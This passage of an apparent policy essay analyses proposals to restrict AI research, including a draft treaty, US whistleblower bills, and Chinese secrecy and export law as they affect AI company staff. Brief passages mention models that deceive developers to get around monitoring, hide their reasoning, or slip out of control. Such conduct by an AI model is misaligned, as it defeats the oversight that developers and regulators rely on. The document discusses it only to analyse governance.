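MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) goes further. It drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training that evades monitoring, and on better AI chips. An international body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. The draft cites born secrecy, deemed exports and patent secrecy orders as precedents.

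The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while runs below 10²² would need no approval. To explain why limits on computing are not enough, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for *t* years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take:

operations = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

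The computation needed to train an equally capable model falls from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² after about 4.2 years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need roughly two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and a week to perform 10²². Someone with those chips could then train, in a week and with no monitoring, a model as capable as one the treaty was written to prevent. A single breakthrough could shorten the 4.2 years. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

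The trend might slow by itself if nobody could run large experiments, since researchers often need them to find out whether a method works. But the calculation shows that a limit on computing power gets weaker every year that methods improve.

To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. They could offer asylum and money to whistleblowers, whose main role would be to expose banned research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that governments could abuse the monitoring. They answer that uncontrolled development could leave a handful of people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. They also accept that the political will for a treaty does not exist.

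### Secrecy orders on patents

The United States has controlled some privately developed ideas for a century. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defence agency can have the Patent Office order an applicant to keep an invention secret, even if the applicant worked alone and without government money. An AI company that applied for a patent on a training method could receive such an order. It could avoid this by keeping the method a trade secret, so the Act is a poor tool for controlling AI research.

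A 1980 U.S. House of Representatives report on the government's classification of private ideas harshly criticized the system of secrecy orders. Congress had meant the orders for wartime, but the 1951 Act let them last until six months after President Truman's national emergency ended, which turned out to be March 1979. The number of orders in force peaked at 6,149 in 1958 and then stayed between 4,100 and 5,100 for twenty years.

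An agency head only had to think that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", and in the defence agencies officials far down the ranks could make that decision. No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Inventors could claim compensation, but the committee heard of only 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. Ten of the claims were denied.

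One secrecy order covered a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles that the Conductron Corporation made for the F-111 aircraft. The tiles were classified, so the Air Force could not simply throw away the scrap. By 1970 there were 27,000 pounds of it, and destroying it would have cost around $650,000 and coated the furnace with classified metal. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the secrecy order lasted until February 1975.

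The drawbacks are easier to show than the benefits, because nobody knows what a foreign military would have done with the inventions. Congress left the Act largely unchanged after the report.

### Voluntary review of cryptography

In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two private encryption inventions, one by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and one by a group of inventors in Seattle. Both orders caused public controversy, and the government withdrew them within months. The NSA then tried persuasion. At its request, the American Council on Education convened a study group, which in 1981 recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

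Researchers could ignore the arrangement, so it burdened them little, but it also couldn't prevent someone else from publishing what they withheld. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle at the NSA's request, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Open research went on to produce much of the encryption that now protects payments and private messages. A legal ban might have kept some of that encryption from foreign governments, as the NSA intended, and from everyone else as well.

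AI has revived the question. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic showed several outside cryptographers results on lattices, the mathematics behind some new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic published the results two weeks later with a link to the experts' verdict, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). The experts belonged to a newly formed panel of 21. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards, far too many to be practical, although the panel expected others to improve the attack.

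This was a good way to handle a sensitive result. People outside the company checked how dangerous it was, and then everyone could read it. But it was an easy case, because the attack did not yet threaten anyone.

In a harder case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The findings stayed secret for months without a new statute. However, outsiders cannot check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat the way they could check the lattice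 results.

An employee who thought the public deserved an earlier warning might already have faced a legal problem. The export control list covers tools for breaking encryption and the technology for developing them, so sending the method privately to a foreign expert could have required a licence. Saying only that the weaknesses existed would probably not have required one.

### How AI research differs from bomb design

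Nuclear secrecy covers a fairly concrete subject, so an official can usually tell whether a document concerns weapon design or uranium enrichment. The MIRI treaty's test is whether research would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, which requires a forecast about something nobody has built. Small changes in wording can also change what the clause covers. Another version, *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers improved methods for creating frontier models that make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Read literally, that includes a training method whose only benefit is that a chatbot uses less electricity.

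Many more people also understand AI than understood nuclear physics, which was still a small field when its scientists began withholding papers. Scher and colleagues estimate that 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions, perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge. The leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, so they might keep a new method secret, but they can't do the same for methods that are already known.

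Even a new method is hard to keep secret. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that the valuable ideas are often short enough to pass on in conversation, and identify 44 ways such ideas can leak. The strongest protection would require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether that would be worthwhile.

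A country that steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Training frontier AI similarly takes thousands of advanced chips, but people can rent chips, and better methods reduce the number they need. Mark and Scher concede that the barriers are much lower than for nuclear weapons and that anyone can begin developing AI on a personal computer. These lower barriers make secrecy about methods more valuable and harder to enforce.

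For whistleblowers, the most important difference is that safety findings and capability findings overlap more in AI than in nuclear research. At Rocky Flats, a chemist could report plutonium in the soil outside the fence without revealing anything about the bomb. In AI, the same discovery can make a model both safer and more capable. For example, developers routinely train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a technique that came partly from safety research and helped turn language models into popular products.

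Suppose an employee finds that a new training method teaches a model to hide its reasoning. The employee could say, without describing the method, that managers ignored the problem. But an outside expert would need the method to check the claim, and the law would restrict the method. The MIRI treaty's article on restricted research exempts specific applications but does not expressly exempt safety research.

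### Whether a restricted class would be worth it

Supporters can use Judge Warren's argument that nobody can take back a publication. If someone published a way to train a dangerous model on a few ordinary computers, limits on chips would permanently stop working. A company that voluntarily withheld the discovery might fall behind a rival that published, whereas a law would bind both. Keeping a single result secret can also matter a great deal, as it may have with the American graphite measurements.

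Opponents can reply that others will make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote in December 2026 that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in that view, but MIRI's own figures support it where one country acts alone. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Such a law would also deny university researchers the methods they need to find mistakes and give officials a new way to hide their own mistakes.

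The objection about rediscovery is therefore much stronger against an American statute than against a treaty that China had joined and inspectors could verify. A statute is easiest to justify for a short list of findings that would do specific harm, such as a practical way to break widely used encryption before its users can replace it. A ban on publishing that kind of finding might even meet the Pentagon Papers standard. For training methods in general, the harm is too uncertain and the boundary too vague to justify a statute.

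### Protecting safety reports

If Congress did pass such a law, it could start by barring officials from ever restricting disclosure of the fact that a model failed a test, of who knew, and of what they did about it. The law's restrictions would then not cover the accusation (item (a)) or most of the test results (item (b)).

Employees would need people to whom they could lawfully give the technical evidence without their employer's permission. Those people would need enough expertise to judge the evidence, and security clearances in advance, since a clearance can take months. At least some of them should work outside the agency that imposed the restriction. The MIRI treaty would require each country to set up a secure channel for researchers who accidentally discover restricted findings. The channel would be meant to contain discoveries, but a law could also let it accept safety reports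 and require an answer to them.

A restriction should also end on a fixed date unless an official gives fresh reasons to extend it. The Conductron order shows what happens without such a limit. A short limit would suit AI better than nuclear physics, because a two-year-old AI method may be obsolete or widely known.

Courts would need to be able to read the restricted material and quickly reject a restriction. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that judges expect of a licensing system: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden of proof on the government. Congress could require the same safeguards for restrictions on research. They would be hard to reconcile with Mark and Scher's wish to exempt the agency from public comment, since a researcher might first learn of a new restricted category when it already applied to their work.

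Executive Order 13526 already forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. A new statute could repeat the ban, but the *Reynolds* case shows that such a rule achieves little if nobody independent reads the documents. An inspector general with full access could read them, and the law could set a deadline for a public summary stating whether the model had failed and whether anyone had acted on the warning.

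## Where AI whistleblower laws meet federal secrecy and export law

Congress and the states have written several laws and bills to protect AI employees who report dangers, mainly by limiting what employers may do. An engineer fired for a protected report can sue for damages and sometimes get the job back. But these laws do not stop the government from prosecuting the engineer for an unlicensed export or for communicating Restricted Data.

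An employee could therefore win a retaliation case against the company and still go to prison. Suppose an engineer gives California's Attorney General a transcript in which a model describes a working nuclear weapon. State law might forbid the company from firing the engineer for this, but federal prosecutors could still bring charges under the Atomic Energy Act, because a state official has no automatic right to see Restricted Data.

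### Five laws and bills

| | Status in early December 2026 | Reports covered | Outside recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | Senate bill, not enacted | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a serious danger | Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic dangers; violations of SB 53 itself | State Attorney General, federal authorities |
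| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | None; the state's general whistleblower law applies instead | Public bodies, under the general law |
| Great American AI Act, section 113 | Discussion draft | Violations of federal law involving AI | Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | House bill, since revised | Critical safety incidents, with no protection from retaliation | Commerce Department |

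None of the five protects a report to a journalist or a foreign regulator.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced S. 1792 in May 2025. Its House companion went to committee the same month and had not been voted on by January 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote.

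S. 1792 matters most for dangers that are not yet illegal. It protects reports of a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. Congress has long applied this standard of danger to federal employees, but the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for two non-profits, warn that an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. For example, managers who released a model after it failed a safety test might say they had added a filter.

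Section 113 of the draft text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) is narrower because it defines an "AI violation" only as a violation of federal law. Other parts of the draft would require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so ignoring a failed test could sometimes count as a violation. Section 113 also covers "any other lawful disclosure" of the kind the Whistleblower Protection Act protects for federal employees, which includes reports of serious dangers. It is unclear whether this would give private staff the same protection. The sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*) mentions only people "lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law".

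The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reworked part of that draft in July and left out the whistleblower section. It would let any member of the public confidentially report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department. These incidents include the theft of a frontier model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The list does not include failed tests. Commerce would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

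Of the five, only California's SB 53 already protects AI employees specifically. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The main protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The danger an employee reports must also be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but reports that a company violated SB 53 do not have to meet that threshold.

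New York's general whistleblower law is broader in some ways. It protects employees and many independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. They must usually try in good faith to tell the employer before going to a public body.

### The word "lawful"

Section 113 forbids retaliation "because of any lawful act" in making a report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report corporate fraud, uses the same phrase, and S. 1792 appears to as well. Section 113 doesn't mention classified or export-controlled information, but "lawful" probably excludes a disclosure that breaks secrecy or export law, as it would in the Stop Stealing our Chips Act.

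An employee might also lose this protection through an honest mistake. Under section 113, the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company broke the law, but the text does not apply that standard to whether the disclosure itself was lawful. An unlicensed export can be a civil violation even without fault, so an employee who misread one paragraph of a transcript might have acted unlawfully. A court could avoid this result by reading "lawful" to exclude only deliberate wrongdoing, but the draft does not require it to.

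SB 53 and New York's general law define protected reports by their content and recipient, and do not appear to require a "lawful act". This makes it easier to sue an employer, but state law can't change what federal law forbids.

### What a state can protect

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), for example, the Supreme Court held that the federal government could ban cannabis that California allowed patients to grow for medical use. So although California can tell its Attorney General to accept safety reports, it can't issue an export licence or authorise anyone to receive Restricted Data. This limit matters mainly when a transcript contains Restricted Data or classified information, or when the employee also sends controlled technology abroad.

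A state may sometimes be able to compensate an employee who broke a federal rule. Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained that colleagues were leaving uranium contamination on worktables. To prove it, she left one contaminated table uncleaned and marked the spots with red tape. The company disciplined her for deliberately failing to clean it, and she eventually lost her job. Federal law denies its own whistleblower remedy to nuclear workers who deliberately cause a safety violation. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this exclusion did not stop her from suing under state law for emotional distress.

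The decision helps whistleblowers, but English had left a table dirty and had not revealed a secret. A company could argue that a state award to someone who disclosed Restricted Data would undermine federal law much more directly.

Many disclosures could combine lawful and unlawful parts. Suppose a safety engineer reports a failed test to California's Attorney General, then emails a controlled transcript to an expert in Mexico without the required licence. The company fires the engineer, citing the email. Under SB 53, the engineer must show that the report to the Attorney General contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the engineer anyway for a legitimate reason. Section 113 would use a similar test.

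If an employee makes a lawful report on Monday and an unlawful disclosure by email on Tuesday, the report is still protected, but the email gives the company a defence for firing them. The result could depend on whether the company had fired other people for similar emails, or whether a manager had complained about the report. Gitau and colleagues want S. 1792 to include a rebuttable presumption of retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a report, as a California law does. An employee who put the report and the disclosure in the same email would find it harder to show that the company objected to the lawful part.

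Congress could also remove some state protections. The Great American AI Act draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could override three state laws on frontier developers. SB 53's whistleblower provisions might be overridden along with the rest of that law, while the general whistleblower laws in California and New York would remain in force. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would override certain state duties concerning disclosures and reports by developers. Those duties probably do not include rules protecting employees who make their own reports. Congress now seems less interested in overriding state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that none of the three main frontier AI bills pending on December 4, including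 the revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

### The air marshal and the regulation

The Whistleblower Protection Act, an older and more precise law, protects federal employees who report illegality or a substantial and specific danger, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law" or an executive order requires secrecy for national defence or foreign affairs. The Supreme Court interpreted the first exception in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

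In July 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, attended a briefing about a possible hijacking plot. Within days, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas. A supervisor told MacLean the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean thought the cancellations were dangerous and told a reporter. After the story appeared and members of Congress objected, the TSA reversed its decision. It fired MacLean in 2006, after learning he was the source, because its regulations banned disclosing information about air marshals' deployments.

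The Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same section, so the majority concluded that "law" alone did not include an agency's regulations. The government also relied on a statute that required the TSA to ban disclosures harmful to transport security. The majority replied that this statute left the agency to decide what to ban and did not itself prohibit anything. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ban came from a statute because Congress had required it.

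The ruling affects each kind of secrecy differently. The Atomic Energy Act itself forbids certain communications of Restricted Data, so those disclosures are "specifically prohibited by law". The separate exception for executive orders covers properly classified information.

Export control law looks more like the law in MacLean's case. The Export Control Reform Act requires Commerce to control sensitive items, but the EAR and the control list determine which transfers need a licence. A federal employee could argue that a regulation, not a statute, prohibited the disclosure. The government would answer that the Act makes every violation of the EAR unlawful and that Congress included deemed exports in the Act's definitions. The employee probably has the better argument, because a statute that punishes violations of whatever rules Commerce writes doesn't "specifically" prohibit a particular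 disclosure. The Supreme Court has not decided this question.

The argument is weaker for the ITAR because the Arms Export Control Act itself bans unlicensed exports of designated defence articles, although the executive branch decides which articles to designate.

Few people could use this argument. It might help someone at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, who was fired for telling a foreign researcher about a dangerous model. It would not help staff at the National Security Agency, which the Act excludes, or employees of private AI companies. MacLean's case concerned only his job, so it gives no immunity from export penalties.

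If Congress enacted section 113, its reference to the Whistleblower Protection Act might extend *MacLean* to private AI staff. But section 113 protects only "lawful" acts, and violating a binding regulation is ordinarily unlawful, so this restriction could cancel most of the benefit.

### Contractors and nuclear workers

Some employees of AI companies may already have federal whistleblower protection through their company's government work. Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. It covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and of legal violations related to a contract or grant. Employees may report to Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, a court or a responsible manager. A similar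 statute covers defence contractors.

An engineer at an AI company with a federal contract might therefore have a whistleblower claim after reporting a danger, even without a new AI law. The company could argue that the danger must relate to the contract. The statute also excludes much intelligence work, and under federal procurement rules it creates no new right to disclose classified information. In July 2026 the House passed a bill to strengthen protections for contractors' employees, according to the House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

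Nuclear workers have their own whistleblower law, section 5851 of Title 42, which applied in Vera English's case. It protects staff at licensed nuclear facilities and many Energy Department contractors when they testify, report safety violations or refuse to take part in them. An AI company is not covered merely because government scientists test its model. Even a covered worker loses this protection by deliberately violating the Atomic Energy Act without the employer's direction. A worker who knowingly gave Restricted Data to a reporter would probably lose it, even if the disclosure exposed a real danger.

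### Outside evaluators, visas and public warnings

Gitau and colleagues wrote their July 2026 analysis for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research group. They support S. 1792 but want to amend it.

S. 1792 covers only current and former employees and independent contractors, which leaves a gap for outside evaluators, such as a researcher at an independent testing organisation who discovers that a company misreported its test results. Gitau and colleagues would also protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement. They would extend the ban on retaliation to companies that can influence an evaluator's work through a contract, even if another organisation pays the evaluator. This would make it riskier for an AI company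 to get a critical tester removed from a project.

A foreign worker on an H-1B visa who loses their job may also have to leave the country. Under the proposed amendment, an employer that withdrew or declined to renew a visa petition because of a report would be retaliating. A worker who made a credible showing would get permission to work and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. They would not have to win the case first, which is important because such cases can take years. This protection would not include an export licence, so the worker might still be unable to see some of the evidence.

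The most ambitious amendment would protect some disclosures to the press or the public. An employee would qualify if earlier reports had not led to adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believed that official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. Gitau and colleagues would exclude disclosures involving classified information, but they do not mention export-controlled technology or Restricted Data, a category that can include information no official has classified.

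Because of that omission, an employee who reads the exclusion might assume that a transcript is safe to publish if nobody has classified it. Congress could avoid this by naming all three kinds of controlled information.

### Safe recipients, cleared channels and immunity

Congress could name officials who may lawfully receive the evidence. The Whistleblower Protection Act partly does this already. Its protections exclude prohibited disclosures and secret information, but those exclusions do not apply when a federal employee reports to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation. An AI law could name similar recipients for private-sector employees. *Johnson Introduces Bipartisan Bills to Protect Whistleblowers, Safeguard U.S. Defense Technology* (Office of Rep. Julie Johnson, 2025) describes a bill to create a protected route within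 the State Department for reporting export violations.

A list of recipients would mainly help with classified information and Restricted Data, since giving export-controlled technology to a US official in the United States is already lawful. The FRONTIER Act's reporting system might not be secure enough for either kind of information. It would limit access to Commerce staff with a specific need to know, but would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports. A transcript containing Restricted Data could therefore reach an office with no authority to hold it.

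Under a 1998 law, intelligence staff can report an "urgent concern" involving classified information to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to forward a credible complaint to the intelligence committees in Congress. A similar channel for AI could accept reports from company staff and outside evaluators, whether or not they had clearances. It would also need to offer advice before seeing any evidence, so that an employee could describe a transcript in general terms and ask how to deliver it.

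An employee who uses a reporting channel is still at risk unless the law states that using it is not an offence. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not extend to other laws, so it would not excuse an export violation or a disclosure of Restricted Data.

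A similar immunity for AI could cover liability under the Export Control Reform Act, the Arms Export Control Act, the Atomic Energy Act and the laws on classified information. It could protect a person who confidentially gives a designated official information that they reasonably believe shows a serious danger, as long as they take no more than they reasonably need. The immunity would apply whether or not a page was controlled, so an honest mistake about its status would not matter.

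The main objection is that people could use the immunity as cover for theft. An employee caught copying model weights might claim to have been collecting evidence. Limiting the immunity to the report and the copying necessary for it would reduce this risk, though courts would still have to decide what was necessary. The official could also examine the weights on the company's premises, so the employee would rarely need to take them.

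Immunity for publishing controlled details or sending them to any foreign expert is much harder to justify, because the government could not stop further copying. Congress could instead let the designated official authorise a particular foreign expert to check the evidence, and set a deadline for that decision. An employee whose warning depends on that expert could then seek permission instead of breaking the law.

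## Chinese secrecy and export law and AI company staff

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba make the best AI models that anyone can download. Take an engineer at such a company who learns that an unreleased model gives dangerous help with biological weapons and that managers plan to release it anyway. Telling a foreign safety institute, a journalist or a Chinese regulator could break several sets of rules:

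| Rules | Who decides what they cover | Penalties for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law | Government agencies and bodies they authorise; secrecy bureaus settle disputes | Up to seven years in prison for a leak; up to life, or death in the gravest cases, for giving secrets to foreigners |
| Counter-Espionage Law | State security agencies | Up to 15 days' detention and a fine, or prosecution for a crime |
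| Export Control Law | The commerce ministry and military authorities | Up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or ten times the value of the transaction; possible prosecution |
| Catalogue of banned and restricted technologies | The commerce and science ministries | Up to five times the illegal gains; possible prosecution |
| Trade secret rules | Market regulators | Up to 5 million yuan; possible prosecution |

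The prison terms come from China's Criminal Law, which also punishes some leaks that happen through negligence.

### State secrets

Chinese law defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, is identified through legal procedures, and is restricted to a limited group for a set period. The categories in Lexis China's English translation, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), include science and technology as well as economic and social development, so a finding about an AI model could fit. The current version took effect in May 2024 and, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), kept the old definition, whose ambiguity gives the government discretion over whom to prosecute.

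A private company can't normally classify its own work. The *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (NPC Observer, 2024, Chinese text) gives that power to central, provincial and city agencies, which can authorise other bodies to use it. But 国家保密局's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), the national secrecy bureau's classification rules, requires an organisation to classify whatever it derives from classified material, even if it has no power to create new secrets. A company could therefore produce secret results by testing a model for the military, but ordinarily not by testing its own chatbot.

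An engineer may be unable to check whether information is secret. The official lists of what to classify can themselves be secret, and data that are harmless separately can become secret once someone combines them.

Officials may not classify trade secrets, or information that is already lawfully public or has spread beyond anyone's control. A published paper is therefore fairly safe, but an engineer's email to one foreign expert is not. When the authorities investigate a leak, a national or provincial secrecy bureau determines whether the information was a state secret, possibly months after the engineer sent the email. In theory the bureau only recognises a secret that already existed, but the engineer still learns that the information was secret only after sending it.

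The Criminal Law also forbids giving foreigners "intelligence", which need not be officially classified. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court defined it as matters that bear on national security and interests and that are not yet public or should not be public under the relevant rules.

### Work secrets

The 2024 revision added a lower category, "work secrets". These are matters that an organisation produces or obtains while performing its functions, and that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. An October 2023 draft had specified the harm as obstructing the organisation's normal work, or damaging national security or the public interest. The final text is vaguer, leaves the details to separate rules, and sets no penalty of its own.

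Lawyers disagree about how much the rules on work secrets matter to private staff. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that work secrets mainly bind government employees. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School told NBC Chicago that departments might overuse the label and expose people to liability. Geopolitechs probably has the better reading for an ordinary AI company, since "performing functions" describes a public body. However, the law's term for the organisations it covers includes any that handle state secrets, so the position of a developer with classified contracts is less certain.

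### Espionage without a classified document

The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, can apply to unclassified material. In China Daily's translation, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), espionage includes illegally handing over state secrets, intelligence, or any "other document, data, material or article related to national security ...". The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center told businesses in a notice that the law does not define these terms, so almost any document could qualify (NCSC, 2023). The agency's job is to warn companies about China, but the text supports its reading.

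The definition's one real limit is that the act must involve an overseas body or person, someone they instigate or fund, or a Chinese person "in collusion" with them. An engineer who sends an unsolicited warning to the UK AI Security Institute could argue that nobody colluded. If the institute writes back asking for the test logs and the engineer sends them, that argument becomes much weaker.

Secrecy bureaus decide whether something is a state secret or intelligence. The law names no body to decide whether some "other document" relates to national security, so the investigating state security agency presumably makes the first judgement.

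### Export controls and the technology catalogue

Controlled items under the Export Control Law include technical data. The law, as published in China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)* (2020), defines export to include a Chinese citizen or company providing a controlled item to a foreign organisation or individual. A conversation in a Beijing office can therefore count as an export if it passes controlled data to a foreigner, as with an American deemed export. CSET notes in its translation of the 2024 regulation on dual-use items that the rules also cover transfers from the mainland to Hong Kong, so a reporter there is not a domestic recipient.

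Officials can also control unlisted items. They can impose temporary controls for up to two years, which they must announce and may extend. An exporter needs a licence for any unlisted technology if it knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that the transfer may endanger "national security or interest". This rule resembles an is-informed letter, but the duty can apply without one. Anyone unsure whether they need a licence may ask the authorities, who must answer promptly, but the engineer would reveal their plan by asking.

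Another article forbids giving foreigners "export control-related information" that may endanger national security or interests. An engineer who told a foreign official how their company obtained restricted American chips could violate this article.

The separate Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, the ministries added several AI entries to the restricted part. They cover speech synthesis, interactive AI interfaces (including speech recognition), and personalised recommendations based on data analysis. None of those entries mentions large language models or their weights.

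The regulations behind the catalogue define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. A private warning doesn't fit that definition well, so the catalogue is a bigger obstacle for a company that wants to sell itself to a foreign buyer than for a whistleblower.

### Whom the engineer could tell

For staff at Chinese AI companies, a foreign safety institute is the legally riskiest recipient of a disclosure. US export and secrecy law rarely controls a memo about managers ignoring a failed test, but in China the same memo could be a document "related to national security or interests", particularly if the test concerned weapons. A transcript with instructions for making a toxin could also contain controlled dual-use technology, and unreleased model weights are almost certainly a trade secret.

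Disclosure to a foreign journalist raises the same problems. The export and espionage rules matter less with a Chinese journalist, but publication must still comply with the secrecy rules. Online platforms must stop transmitting a suspected state secret, keep records, report it and delete it when the authorities ask. A warning published online might therefore disappear quickly, and the police might learn the engineer's name.

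Telling a Chinese regulator is safer than telling a journalist or a foreign institute. 国家市场监督管理总局's *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), the market regulator's trade secret rules, took effect that June. They cover algorithms, code and data from failed experiments, so the results of a safety test could be a trade secret. But lawfully disclosing a trade secret to a state body to expose a crime or protect the public interest is generally not an infringement. This exception does not cover disclosures to journalists or foreign institutes.

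It also covers disclosing the information but does not mention collecting it. The same rules treat unauthorised transfers to a private email account or cloud drive as an improper way of obtaining trade secrets. An engineer would do better to describe the evidence and let the regulator demand it from the company. If any of it is a state secret, even a government official may need approval to see it, and the engineer must not discuss it in private messages.

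### Protection for people who report

Chinese law protects some reports to the state. Anyone may report an export control violation, and the authorities must keep the person's identity confidential. The Counter-Espionage Law provides confidentiality and rewards for people who report espionage. Neither provision protects someone who reports that a model is dangerous, unless the danger involves one of those offences.

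Protection from retaliation is weaker. The Criminal Law punishes state officials who abuse their power to retaliate against someone who reports them, but the offence does not cover managers at private companies. Under general labour law, a worker dismissed unlawfully can claim the job back or double the usual severance pay. China appears to have no equivalent of California's SB 53. An engineer who warns only their own managers avoids most of the secrecy problems, as long as everyone who receives the warning is allowed to see the material, but has little special protection against retaliation.

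### Published papers and open weights

Once a company has lawfully released a paper or a model, secrecy law bars officials from classifying it, and it is no longer a trade secret. A foreign institute can download a released model and look for the failure itself, so the engineer does not need to send the weights. Telling the institute where to look is still risky if the tip comes from unpublished tests.

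Export law is less clear. The Export Control Law's articles on scope and licensing do not exclude published information. In October 2025 the commerce ministry restricted certain rare-earth technologies but exempted any that were already in the public domain or came from basic research. Under the same notice, anyone who published the controlled technology without permission could be penalised. The notice did not concern AI, and China suspended it a month later, but it suggests that the ministry sees unauthorised publication as a violation in itself.

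The authorities have let Chinese companies publish model weights for years, so they evidently don't treat an ordinary release as an illegal export. But this tolerance is not a written exemption, and it applies to releases the company has chosen to make, so an engineer who posted an unreleased model could not count on it.

### Official limits on travel and takeovers

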